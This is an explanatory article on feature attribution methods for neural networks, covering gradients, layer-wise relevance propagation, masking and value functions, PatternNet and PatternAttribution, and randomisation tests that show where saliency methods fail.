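# Interpreting neural network predictions with signal methods, sampling, Shapley values and interactions

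## What it means to explain a prediction

Feature attribution is a family of machine learning techniques for explaining a single output of a trained model. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The numbers that govern this arithmetic, called weights, come from training on data. A large network has so many weights that a person can learn almost nothing from reading them about why it labelled one photograph "dog" and another "wolf". Attribution methods instead divide the input into features, such as pixels, image patches, words or table columns, and give each feature a number, called its attribution, for how much it contributed to the prediction.

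People want such numbers mostly for practical reasons. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) gives medical diagnosis as an example. Tissue images contain artefacts of image quality or poor annotation that are unrelated to disease, and a network trained on too few images may come to rely on them. The network would still look accurate on other images with the same artefacts, but an attribution that highlights the artefacts would be a warning sign.

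The model is a function f that takes an input x with d features, x₁ to x_d, and returns one real number f(x). Most networks return more than one number, so the user must first choose a single number to explain. For an image classifier, this is usually the score of one class, and the explanation of the "dog" score may look different from the explanation of the "wolf" score for the same photograph. For a language model, *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) uses a logit difference, which is the model's raw score for one candidate next word minus its raw score for another. Longer answers need a further convention, and the evaluation in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) holds both the prompt and the response fixed before it scores the words of the prompt.

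Explanations of this kind are local. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) contrast them with global explanations, which describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. For a diagnostic model, a local explanation covers the diagnosis of one patient, while a global explanation covers the weight the model generally gives to age.

The result is a list of d scores, positive for features that raised the output and negative for features that lowered it. For images, people usually draw the scores as a heat map over the picture. Samek and colleagues give a small example with a table instead, where a two-layer network predicts that a batch of concrete will have low compressive strength. According to the scores, a low cement content and a below-average age lowered the prediction, and a large amount of blast furnace slag partly offset them. An engineer would learn more from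 this than a reader who does not know what slag does for concrete, and the choice of features matters for the same reason. Single pixels mean little to anyone, which is why attribution methods for images often score patches, as Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*. In text, the natural unit is the word. Some methods also score sets of features, for cases where two words together do something that neither does alone.

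Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that a list of d scores has d unknowns while the prediction is only one number, so infinitely many lists fit. Researchers narrow the choice by requiring properties that a good list should have. A common requirement is completeness, which means that the scores must add up to the output, or to the difference between the output and the output for some reference input. Many lists still meet these requirements, and each method picks one by making further assumptions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that attribution results have meaning only relative to those assumptions, and ask researchers to report them.

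### Gradients and relevance scores

The oldest widely used approach for deep networks uses the gradient. The gradient of f at x gives, for each feature, the rate at which the output would change if that feature changed by a tiny amount, and a network can compute it for all features in a single backward pass. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to draw a saliency map, a picture of the pixels to which a class score is most sensitive. Because sensitivity doesn't measure contribution, later methods multiply the gradient by the feature's value or by its difference from a reference value. Integrated Gradients, for example, averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one before multiplying, and its scores are complete. Averaging also helps because the gradient can be noisy. When Samek and colleagues fed the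 image network VGG-16 successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, the gradient of the "barbell" score fluctuated much faster than the score itself.

Relevance methods start from the output score and redistribute it backward through the network. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), in which each unit divides its share of the score among the units in the layer below, roughly in proportion to what each of them contributed. *What is relevant in a text document?* explains, for a network that sorts texts by topic, that the relevance scores in every layer sum to the prediction score, down to the individual input variables. Several rules exist for dividing the score, and the simplest equals the gradient multiplied by the input for common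 types of network.

### Function, signal and attribution

Heat maps from different methods look alike but can answer different questions. *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) separates three: what the model does to the input to get its output (the function), what in the input the model detected (the signal), and how much each part of the signal contributed to the output (the attribution).

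A case modelled on their toy example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a model reads two sensors. The first registers a quantity of interest plus a disturbance, and the second registers only the disturbance. The model's function subtracts the second reading from the first, with weights of equal size on both sensors. The signal is the quantity of interest, which is present only in the first sensor. Kindermans and colleagues compute the attribution by multiplying the signal by the weights, feature by feature, so the first sensor receives all of the output and the second receives nothing. Anyone who assumed the weights showed what the model had detected would wrongly conclude that the second sensor holds evidence about the quantity.

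In this scheme, gradients and saliency maps describe the function, while LRP is meant to show the attribution. DeConvNet, described in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), is meant to show the signal. It projects the activity of a unit inside the network back to the pixels to show the pattern that activated the unit. But it doesn't always recover the signal. Kindermans and colleagues note that for a purely linear model, such as the one with two sensors, DeConvNet returns the weights. The model uses these weights, which they call the filter, to extract its output, but the filter need not resemble what the model extracts.

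### Masked inputs and the value function

Methods also differ in what access they require. Gradients require access to the network's derivatives, and LRP requires access to every layer. The signal methods of Kindermans and colleagues need both the weights and training data. Other methods only require that the user can submit inputs and read outputs. The simplest is occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus also used. The user covers one part of an image, runs the network again, and records how far the class score falls. Samek and colleagues observe that occlusion works even on a network that is available only through an online service and whose code outsiders have never seen. Commercial language models are now normally available only in this way. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that the interfaces of proprietary models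 do not provide gradients, which leaves methods that alter the input and observe the output. It adds that these methods need a great deal of computation when the model has to generate text.

The time needed to compute an explanation depends on the number of model evaluations, that is, runs of the network on one input. On VGG-16, Samek and colleagues computed about 204 LRP explanations per second, against 5.8 for a version of Integrated Gradients with 25 evaluations per image and 2.4 for occlusion. The absolute speeds reflect the hardware of the time, but the imbalance has persisted. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) describe it for the internal components of language models. A gradient method covers all components in one backward pass, while an experiment that swaps components out needs a run for each. Arora and colleagues nevertheless regard gradients as an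 unreliable substitute for the experiments. A complete account of n components, including their combined effects, would take 2ⁿ runs. The same is true of input features, so a complete account would take 8 runs for three words and more than a million for twenty.

A masked input keeps the values of only a chosen set S of features, while the rest are absent or replaced by substitutes. The value function v(S) is the model's output, as one number, for that masked input. If S contains all the features, v(S) is f(x), and if S is empty, v(S) is the output when the model gets no information about this particular input. Most networks cannot run with missing features, so the gaps must be filled with substitutes such as zeros, a blur or values from other examples, and the choice affects every score computed afterwards. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model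 Explanation Methods*, state the one condition that any such scheme must meet: the result must not depend on the original values of the features outside S.

Covert and colleagues found 26 published methods that work by removing features, and showed that each is defined by three choices: how it removes features, which model behaviour it tracks, and how it summarizes the results into an explanation. Fixing v(S) settles the first two choices, so two methods can use the same v and still give different scores because they summarize it differently.

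### An example with three words

An imaginary model scores the sentiment of film reviews, with positive scores for praise and negative scores for criticism. The table gives its output for each subset of words kept from the input "not bad film".

| Words kept (S) | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| "not" | −1 |
| "bad" | −3 |
| "film" | 0 |
| "not", "bad" | +2 |
| "not", "film" | −1 |
| "bad", "film" | −3 |
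| "not", "bad", "film" | +2 |

"Film" never changes the model's output. "Not" alone is mildly negative and "bad" alone is strongly negative, but "not bad" is faint praise. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that many well-known methods explain a prediction as a sum of a starting value and one fixed number for each feature present. No sum of this kind can reproduce the table. With a starting value of 0, the single words force −1 for "not" and −3 for "bad", so "not bad" would be −4, but the model returns +2.

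Real language models behave similarly. Zhou and colleagues studied prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", where "not" affects the answer only in combination with the word it negates. They gave six open language models 648 pairs of prompts with and without a negation. Adding the negation shifted the logit difference towards the right answer in 95 to 98 percent of the pairs, although the models still preferred the wrong answer on roughly half of the negated prompts. In two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the researchers found evidence that the network builds a representation of the whole phrase ("not gas" is represented as something close to "solid" or "liquid") and, to a lesser degree, suppresses the negated word. The study examined internal components and did not compute scores for input words, but it suggests that the "not bad" problem is not limited to artificial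 examples.

One could score "bad" by showing the model the word by itself. The output drops from 0 to −3, so "bad" gets −3. One could also delete it from the full phrase, as occlusion does. The output drops from +2 to −1, so "bad" gets +3. Both measurements are correct, but neither method produces scores that add up to the full phrase's output of +2. Showing each word alone gives −1 for "not", −3 for "bad" and 0 for "film", which sum to −4. Deleting each word in turn gives +5, +3 and 0, which sum to +8.

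Completeness narrows the choice only a little. If "film" gets 0 because it never makes a difference, "not" and "bad" must share +2. Giving "not" +5 and "bad" −3 treats "bad" as the negative word it is and credits "not" with reversing its effect. Giving "not" −1 and "bad" +3 switches these roles. Someone who thinks the credit belongs to the phrase rather than to either word might prefer +1 each. All three splits satisfy completeness, and the table doesn't determine which is fair.

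The main families of methods explain predictions differently. Signal methods use training data, rather than the table, to estimate which part of the input the network detected. Methods based on random perturbation run the network on a sample of altered inputs and fit a simple model, called a surrogate, to the outputs. This remains feasible when a full table would have millions of rows. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average the effect of adding "bad" over all the orders in which the words could be added. Interaction methods assign the pair "not bad" its own number instead of dividing the whole prediction among single words.

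## Estimating which part of the input the network detected

Kindermans and colleagues' explanation methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, build on an analysis of linear models from brain imaging. Researchers train these models to read a mental state from many channels (electrodes or scanner locations) at once, and often draw the weights as a map of where in the brain the state shows up. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned that such maps can be wrong, because a channel with no trace of the mental state can get a large weight and a channel that contains it can get a small one. A surgeon who relied on the weights could cut in the wrong place.

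### Filters and patterns in a linear model

The model with two sensors is the smallest case of this problem. Write y for the quantity of interest and e for the disturbance, which is independent of it. The two readings are then

x = y·(1, 0) + e·(1, 1).

The term y·(1, 0) is the signal, and e·(1, 1) is the distractor, the part of the input that carries no information about y. The direction (1, 0), along which the input moves when y changes, is called the pattern. A linear model computes w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and with the filter w = (1, −1) it returns y exactly, however large e is.

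Suppose y = 1 and e = 2. The sensors read (3, 2) and the model returns 3 − 2 = 1. The gradient is the filter itself, (1, −1), which suggests that the sensors matter equally and in opposite directions. Multiplying the weights by the input gives (3, −2), which for a linear model equals the Shapley values with a baseline of zero. These scores add up to the output, but the first is three times the output and the second is a large negative number, while the true signal is (1, 0).

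Kindermans and colleagues trace the error to the distractor. The scores (3, −2) are the sum of (1, 0) from the signal and (2, −2) from the distractor. The distractor's contributions cancel when the model adds them together but remain in the individual scores.

The distractor also determines the filter's direction. A filter that recovers y must meet two conditions: w·(1, 1) = 0, so that the distractor drops out, and w·(1, 0) = 1, so that the quantity comes through at full size. The first condition forces w to be a multiple of (1, −1), and the second only fixes which multiple. If the distractor reached the second sensor at double strength, the filter would become (1, −½), even though the signal had not changed. If the signal doubled in strength instead, the filter would shrink to (½, −½) and keep its direction.

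The weights alone therefore don't determine the pattern. The filter (1, −1) would be equally correct if the quantity appeared only in the second sensor with its sign reversed. Haufe and colleagues conclude that nonzero weights on both sensors show only that the quantity is present in at least one of them.

Real data usually also contain noise that is independent from sensor to sensor, which no choice of weights can subtract. Kindermans and colleagues note that this noise pulls the filter towards the pattern. If each sensor in the example had its own noise with the same variance as e, the best filter would point along (1, −½), and with much more of this noise it would approach (1, 0). So weights are sometimes a fair guide to the signal, but we can only tell when by looking at the data.

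Even the best linear classifier can have misleading weights. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ on average only in the first of two channels, and the noise in the channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label and the second has 0.04, but the weighted combination reaches 0.92, so using the second channel improves the prediction even though it is uninformative on its own.

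Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to compute the pattern from the filter and the data. For a model with a single output y = w·x, the pattern is

a = cov[x, y] / var[y],

which is the covariance of each feature with the output, divided by the variance of the output. In the two-sensor example, the first sensor's covariance with y equals var[y] and the second sensor's is zero, so a = (1, 0). For several outputs at once, the formula is A = Σₓ W Σ_ŝ⁻¹, where the columns of W are the filters, Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and Σ_ŝ that of the outputs. Haufe and colleagues prove that these are the only patterns that leave a remainder uncorrelated with the outputs.

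A test of the formula used 100 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 measurements from 64 channels in a square grid. The signal made up 10 percent of the data, and a partly overlapping distractor made up 60 percent. The weights of a plain logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. A penalty that pushes many weights to zero raised this to 0.65, and one that keeps all weights small raised it to 0.76. All three sets of weights still had large values in a corner of the grid where there was no signal. The patterns computed with the formula had correlations between 0.96 and 0.99 with the true pattern.

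The true pattern in a real recording is unknown, but estimated patterns can be checked against physics, because the signal from a single electrical source in the brain spreads smoothly over the scalp. Haufe and colleagues examined five patterns from a five-minute recording with 59 electrodes. A single source could reproduce each pattern with a correlation of at least 0.96, while the best fit to the corresponding filters had a correlation of 0.56.

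The simulation also shows that a pattern retains little information about the model. The covariance between each channel and the class label, which requires no model, recovered the true pattern as well as the computed patterns did. Haufe and colleagues point out that the two are proportional for ordinary least-squares regression. A pattern therefore describes how the data vary with the output, but describing how the model computes that output still requires the filter.

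The result also depends on the disturbance being independent of the signal. If the covariance of e and y were half the variance of y, the pattern in the two-sensor example would be (1.5, 0.5), so the second sensor would receive a nonzero score. Haufe and colleagues accept this because such a sensor is statistically related to the quantity. They are more concerned about models that extract the quantity badly, because noise left in the output affects the pattern. They suggest checking a model's accuracy before interpreting its patterns.

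Brain researchers still use this method, now often called the Haufe transformation. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies it to connections between brain regions and justifies it with an almost identical two-feature example. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings but keeps only the size of each entry, because the sign can depend on arbitrary factors such as how the researchers label the classes.

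### Backward rules at a ReLU unit

Each unit in a deep network has its own filter, and most units in the image networks of the 2010s pass their result through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A backward method projects a unit's activity back to the pixels. It starts with a number at that unit and sends it down layer by layer, each time multiplying the number at every unit by that unit's weights and adding up the results. The plain gradient, DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation all do this and differ mainly in what they do at a ReLU.

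Let z be the ReLU's input when the network processed the image, and r the value passed back to the ReLU from the layer above. The table gives each rule and its result for four combinations of z and r.

| Method | Value passed down | z = 2, r = 3 | z = 2, r = −3 | z = −2, r = 3 | z = −2, r = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | r if z > 0, otherwise 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| DeConvNet | r if r > 0, otherwise 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
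| Guided Backpropagation | r if z > 0 and r > 0, otherwise 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient rule computes the exact derivative. Tiny changes to the input don't affect the output through a unit that was off, so the rule passes nothing back through that unit. The result shows how sensitive the output is to each part of the input, and negative values are as meaningful as positive ones.

DeConvNet is meant to show the signal instead. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus pick one activation, set all others in its layer to zero, and then repeat three steps until they reach the pixels. The unpooling step reverses max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, by putting values back at the positions of the maxima, called switches, that were recorded during the forward pass. The rectifying step sets negative values to zero. Zeiler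 and Fergus reason that the forward activations were never negative, so their reconstruction shouldn't be either. The filtering step applies the transposed weights.

The nine image patches that most activated one unit type in the fifth layer seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that it was responding to grass in the background. Projections from an earlier network also revealed artefacts in its second layer. Zeiler and Fergus traced these to the coarse steps the first layer took across the image, and a network with smaller filters and finer steps classified better. They checked a few projections by occlusion, and the unit's activity fell sharply when a grey square hid the region shown in the projection. This confirms the location, but a projection can still show the wrong content there.

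Guided Backpropagation came from an attempt to apply DeConvNet to a network without max-pooling, which has no switches. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (*Striving for Simplicity*, 2014) found that DeConvNet then failed to produce recognisable structure for the higher layers. They explain that higher units respond to many different images, so no single picture represents them, and a reconstruction has to use the particular image at hand. The gradient rule does this through z. Guided Backpropagation combines this rule with DeConvNet's, which also removes negative values during the backward pass. Those values belong to units that lower the activation under study, and the method is meant to show the part of the image that raises it.

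To compare the methods, Springenberg and colleagues added max-pooling to their network after training, which gave them switches. Guided Backpropagation worked equally well with and without the switches, while DeConvNet failed completely without them. Adding pooling late might have put DeConvNet at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison on a network trained with pooling from the start. Guided Backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures. They judged the methods only by how the pictures looked, and later tests cast doubt on what such sharp pictures reveal about the network.

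Without a ReLU, the three rules are identical, so on the two-sensor model Guided Backpropagation, like DeConvNet, returns only the filter. Kindermans and colleagues infer that both methods implicitly assume that when a unit's output changes, its input changes along the unit's weight vector. The two-sensor model violates this assumption, but a deep network might still satisfy it, so the researchers needed a way to measure how well a direction captures a unit's signal.

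### Learning the patterns

For a single unit with filter w and output y = w·x, before any ReLU, a signal estimator S takes the input x and returns an estimate ŝ of the signal. The estimated distractor is x − ŝ. An obvious requirement is that the filter give the same output for ŝ as for x, so w·ŝ = y. This barely narrows the choice, because almost any direction u meets the requirement when scaled as ŝ = u·y/(w·u).

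Kindermans and colleagues therefore look at what is left over. If the guess has captured the signal, the remainder should reveal nothing about y. Their quality measure is

ρ(S) = 1 − max over v of corr(w·x, v·(x − S(x))).

The vector v contains the weights of the linear model that best predicts the output from the remainder. The score ρ is 1 if this model's predictions have no correlation with the output, and 0 if the model predicts the output perfectly.

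The next table shows the results of four estimators for the reading (3, 2), where y = 1 and e = 2. The values of ρ are for the case where y and e have equal variance.

| Estimator | Estimated signal | Remainder | ρ | Weights times estimated signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input | (3, 2) | (0, 0) | undefined | (3, −2) |
| Filter direction (1, −1) | (½, −½) | (2½, 2½) | 0.55 | (½, ½) |
| Arbitrary direction (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (3, 3) | 0.29 | (0, 1) |
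| Pattern (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 2) | 1 | (1, 0) |

The scores in the last column add up to the output of 1 in every row, so completeness cannot distinguish the good estimator from the bad ones. The measure ρ can, except when an estimator treats the whole input as signal. That leaves no remainder to examine, so ρ cannot detect the estimator's errors. This exception matters because, as Kindermans and colleagues show, the simplest rule of LRP implicitly uses that estimator.

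The best estimator follows from the measure. No v can predict the output y from the remainder if the remainder has zero covariance with y, which means that cov[x, y] = cov[S(x), y]. If the signal is a fixed direction multiplied by the output, S(x) = a·y, then cov[S(x), y] = a·var[y], so a = cov[x, y]/var[y]. This is Haufe and colleagues' pattern. Kindermans and colleagues apply it to each unit of a network and call it the linear estimator.

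A ReLU complicates this. When y is negative the unit outputs zero anyway, so training puts no pressure on the filter to cancel disturbances that occur only in such inputs. An average over all inputs mixes those disturbances into the pattern. The two-component estimator therefore uses one pattern, a₊, when y is positive, and another, a₋, when it is not. The formula for the positive case is

a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]·E[y]) / (w·E₊[xy] − w·E₊[x]·E[y]).

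E₊ is the average over training inputs for which y is positive, and E[y] is the average output over all inputs. The numerator is a vector that corresponds to the covariance. The denominator is a number that scales the pattern so that w·a₊ = 1. The formula for a₋ replaces E₊ with the average over the other inputs. In the two-sensor example, a₊ is again (1, 0) if the disturbance averages zero.

### From patterns to explanations

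PatternNet combines the estimates for single units into an estimate of the signal in the whole input. It computes the patterns once, in a pass through training data. To explain a prediction, it runs the network on the input and records which ReLU units are on. It then works backward from the output score as if computing the gradient, except that at each layer it multiplies the number at every unit by the unit's pattern a₊ instead of its weights w. Units that were off pass nothing to the layer below. The result estimates what the network detected in the input and has the same shape as the input, including its colour channels.

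PatternAttribution uses the weights multiplied by the pattern, feature by feature, in place of the pattern alone. If r is the number at a unit, the three backward passes send down

- w·r for the gradient,
- a₊·r for PatternNet,
- (w ⊙ a₊)·r for PatternAttribution,

where ⊙ means multiplication feature by feature. Alber (2019), in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, turns a program for one method into a program for the other by changing only which numbers the backward pass uses.

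For the two-sensor model both methods return (1, 0), because the weight on the first sensor is 1. They differ if the units change. If the first sensor registered the quantity at double strength, the pattern would be (2, 0) and the filter (½, −½). For y = 1, PatternNet would then return (2, 0), the part of the reading that comes from the quantity. PatternAttribution would still return (1, 0), how much of the output each sensor accounts for. Because of this difference, Alber displays PatternNet's result in the colours of the input and an attribution as a heat map. Although DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation are signal methods, he shows them as heat maps too because they fail to reproduce the colours.

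Kindermans and colleagues derive PatternAttribution from deep Taylor decomposition, an extension of LRP. For each unit, deep Taylor decomposition uses a root point, an input x₀ at which the unit's output would be zero, and divides the relevance in proportion to w ⊙ (x − x₀). Only x − x₀ receives credit, so the root point is in effect an estimate of the distractor. The simplest LRP rule sets x₀ = 0 and treats the whole input as signal, which is why it returns (3, −2) for the two sensors. Kindermans and colleagues attribute the noisy look of its heat maps to the same error, repeated at every unit. PatternAttribution sets x₀ = x − a₊y, which removes the estimated distractor before dividing the relevance.

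The scores need not be complete for a deep network. Each unit passes down exactly as much relevance as it received, because the entries of w ⊙ a₊ sum to 1. But the patterns are averages over many images, so they can assign some of that relevance to units in the layer below that were off for this image. The backward pass stops at those units, so their share never reaches the input.

### Experiments on VGG-16

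In 2017, Kindermans and colleagues tested their methods on a VGG-16 network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers followed by three dense layers, in which every unit connects to all units in the layer below. They computed the patterns from half of the training images and fitted the vectors v on the other half. All results come from the 50,000 validation images, which they had not used in either step.

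The first experiment measured ρ for the units in each layer. Random directions, included as a lower bound, removed almost none of the correlation between the remainder and the output. The filter direction removed some of it in the first layer, where filters and patterns appear to be similar, but did little better than a random direction in the higher layers. The learned patterns removed far more throughout the network. The linear and two-component estimators performed about equally in the convolutional layers, with one exception. In the dense layers, the two-component estimator was best, and the linear estimator left considerable correlation.

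The learned patterns had an advantage here because Kindermans and colleagues derived them to maximise ρ. The use of separate images rules out simple overfitting, but a high ρ is only weak evidence that the patterns make good explanations. The filters' poor result is more informative, because it suggests that the units of a real network, like the two-sensor model, use much of their weight to cancel distractors, and that the assumption behind DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation fails in most layers.

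The second experiment tested whole heat maps by degrading the images. Kindermans and colleagues divided each image into patches of 9×9 pixels, added up the attribution within each patch, and ranked the patches from highest to lowest. They then replaced the top patch with its average colour, then the top two, and so on up to 100 patches, which is about 16 percent of the image. After each step they recorded the network's confidence in the class it originally predicted. If a heat map correctly marks the evidence for that class, confidence should fall quickly.

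Confidence fell most slowly when the patches were in random order. It fell faster with the linear estimator, faster still with the filter direction, and slightly faster again with the estimator that treats the whole input as signal. It fell fastest, by a large margin, with the two-component estimator, PatternAttribution.

The linear estimator's result fits the theory poorly, because it clearly beat the filter direction on ρ but produced worse heat maps. A good score for single units therefore does not guarantee a good explanation once many layers of estimates are combined. The test also has a weakness. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) point out in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* that images with altered pixels may be unlike anything in the training data, so confidence may fall partly because the image was altered, rather than because evidence was lost.

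Kindermans and colleagues also compared the pictures each method produced from six randomly chosen photographs. PatternNet reconstructed the photographs closely and with plausible colours, without the extra rectification that DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation use. PatternAttribution's heat maps traced the objects more crisply than those of LRP. However, resemblance to the photograph is weak evidence of what the network detected, since a method could reproduce an image's contours without showing which of them the network used.

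Computing the patterns for VGG-16 took three to four hours on four graphics processors, compared with several days to train the network. Measuring ρ took longer, about 24 hours per estimator on a single processor, because every weight vector in the network needs its own regression. Once the patterns are computed, each explanation requires one forward and one backward pass, while Integrated Gradients requires 32 evaluations in Alber's example.

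The patterns are specific to one set of weights, so they must be estimated again if the network is retrained. The derivation also covers only networks built from linear units, ReLUs, max-pooling and a final softmax, the step that turns class scores into probabilities. Alber notes that newer types of layer may need their own backward rules. For example, the attention layers of current language models multiply activations by one another, and a fixed pattern for each weight vector does not describe such a product.

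## Tests of signal methods and the problem of suppressor variables

The sharp pictures from DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation can explain a prediction only if a different prediction would produce a different picture. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, tested this on a trained VGG-16 network with a photograph of a tabby cat. They computed each method's picture for the highest-scoring class and for several randomly chosen classes. The gradient's picture was noisy and changed greatly from class to class. The pictures from DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation were clean but hardly changed, so they could not explain why the network predicted "tabby" rather than another class.

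### Why the same picture appears for every class

Nie and colleagues trace the problem to the backward rules. They analyse a small, untrained network with random weights. It has a convolutional layer whose filters each cover a small patch of the image, followed by a ReLU and a layer that computes class scores. They prove that with enough filters, Guided Backpropagation returns approximately the input image, whichever class the user chooses.

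A patch of two pixels shows how this happens. Suppose the pixels have the values (1, 0) and the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each filter is used by two units, one with a weight of +1 on the class score and one with a weight of −1. Only the filters (1, 1) and (1, −1) give a positive result for this patch, so only their four units are on.

- The gradient adds up the filters of these four units with their signs, which gives (0, 0). In a network with random weights the cancellation is incomplete and leaves noise.
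- Guided Backpropagation keeps only the units that are on and have a weight of +1. The sum is (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which is the patch at twice the brightness.
- DeConvNet keeps every unit with a weight of +1, on or off, and the four filters add up to (0, 0).

Guided Backpropagation still returns (2, 0) for a class with the opposite weights. The forward pass selects filters that resemble the patch, and the ReLU in the backward pass removes the negative weights that would otherwise cancel them.

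Small patches also help, because larger patches need more filters. For patches of 3×3 pixels in three colours, about a thousand filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1. Without local connections, the reconstruction mostly fails. On images of 64×64 pixels, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

DeConvNet returned noise in the random network until Nie and colleagues added max-pooling. The values that max-pooling keeps usually come from active units, so pooling provides the selection of active units that DeConvNet's own rule lacks. This would also explain why Springenberg and colleagues could not get DeConvNet to work without pooling.

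In a trained network the reconstruction is only partial. Filters in the first layer respond mainly to edges, so patches without edges drop out, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. The same parts of the image remain for every class, even though the picture looks as if the network were concentrating on the cat. When Nie and colleagues replaced the trained dense layers with random ones, Guided Backpropagation's picture stayed almost the same, although the class scores depend on those layers. They also altered a photograph of a panda in a way that a person would not notice but that made VGG-16 label it "busby". This changed the gradient's picture but not those of Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet.

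### Randomisation tests

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents two general tests of whether an explanation depends on the network at all. The first replaces the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, which took 17 stages for the image network Inception v3. A variant randomises one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in the others. The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. This network has learned no real relation between images and labels, so its explanations should differ from those of one trained on the correct labels.

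The gradient passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which draws a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation failed. Its maps barely changed when the weights were randomized, and it still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit when the network had been trained on shuffled labels. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) later found a bug in the code that had kept these maps identical even when the early layers were random (*When Explanations Lie*). With corrected code, Guided Backpropagation still ignored the last layer, so the bug had only exaggerated the failure.

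Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input still showed the outline of a bird after several stages of randomisation, but the signs of the scores were scrambled. The rank correlation between the original and new scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, while the correlation between their absolute values stayed much higher. Adebayo and colleagues explain that multiplying by the input makes the image visible in the scores even when the gradient is random.

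They also ran an edge detector, a standard image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Its output images looked very similar to some of the explanations. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird in an explanation may therefore believe that the network relied on the bird's shape, when the outline would have appeared anyway.

Passing these tests is weak evidence in a method's favor. The gradient of the two-sensor model would pass easily because it changes whenever the weights do, but it is still misleading about the second sensor.

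### How later layers lose their influence

Sixt and colleagues found that PatternAttribution also fails the randomisation test. When they randomised the last layer of VGG-16, the PatternAttribution map only changed sign. Deep Taylor decomposition and the common variants of LRP also failed. In a related test on 200 images, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using a structural similarity index that equals 1 for identical pictures. The failing methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The others included the simplest LRP rule and DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance mix.

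The reason is easiest to see for rules that pass on only positive relevance. Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit sends two thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below and one third to the other. All the relevance starts at the first unit for one class and at the second unit for another. One layer down, the shares are (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67). After five layers they are (0.502, 0.498) and (0.498, 0.502), so the explanations for the two classes look the same.

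Each layer's rule is a matrix, and the backward pass multiplies these matrices together. Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of matrices without negative entries approaches a rank-one matrix, which sends every starting vector in the same direction. The proof requires some conditions that dense layers meet. Convolutional layers converge more slowly because each unit connects only to its neighbourhood.

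PatternNet's matrices contain negative entries, but the matrices converge for another reason. A unit's pattern is its filter multiplied by the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs, apart from a scaling factor. Multiplying by the covariance matrix pulls every filter towards the direction in which the inputs vary most, so the patterns within a layer become similar. Sixt and colleagues note that this may be desirable if the common direction is the signal.

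They have no such proof for PatternAttribution, which multiplies patterns by weights. Their evidence is an experiment with a single set of patterns for VGG-16. They placed two random sets of relevance scores at the final layer, sent both back through the network, and measured how closely their directions agreed. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, reached at least 0.99 for PatternAttribution. PatternAttribution converged more slowly than PatternNet, but still exponentially.

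These failures can be hard to notice because photographs in ImageNet usually show one object, and a map of that object looks right whichever class the user asks about. This may also explain why PatternAttribution did so well when Kindermans and colleagues degraded images patch by patch, since that test doesn't require a method to separate two classes. The problem appears in a photograph of a cat and a dog, where one version of LRP gave almost the same map for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

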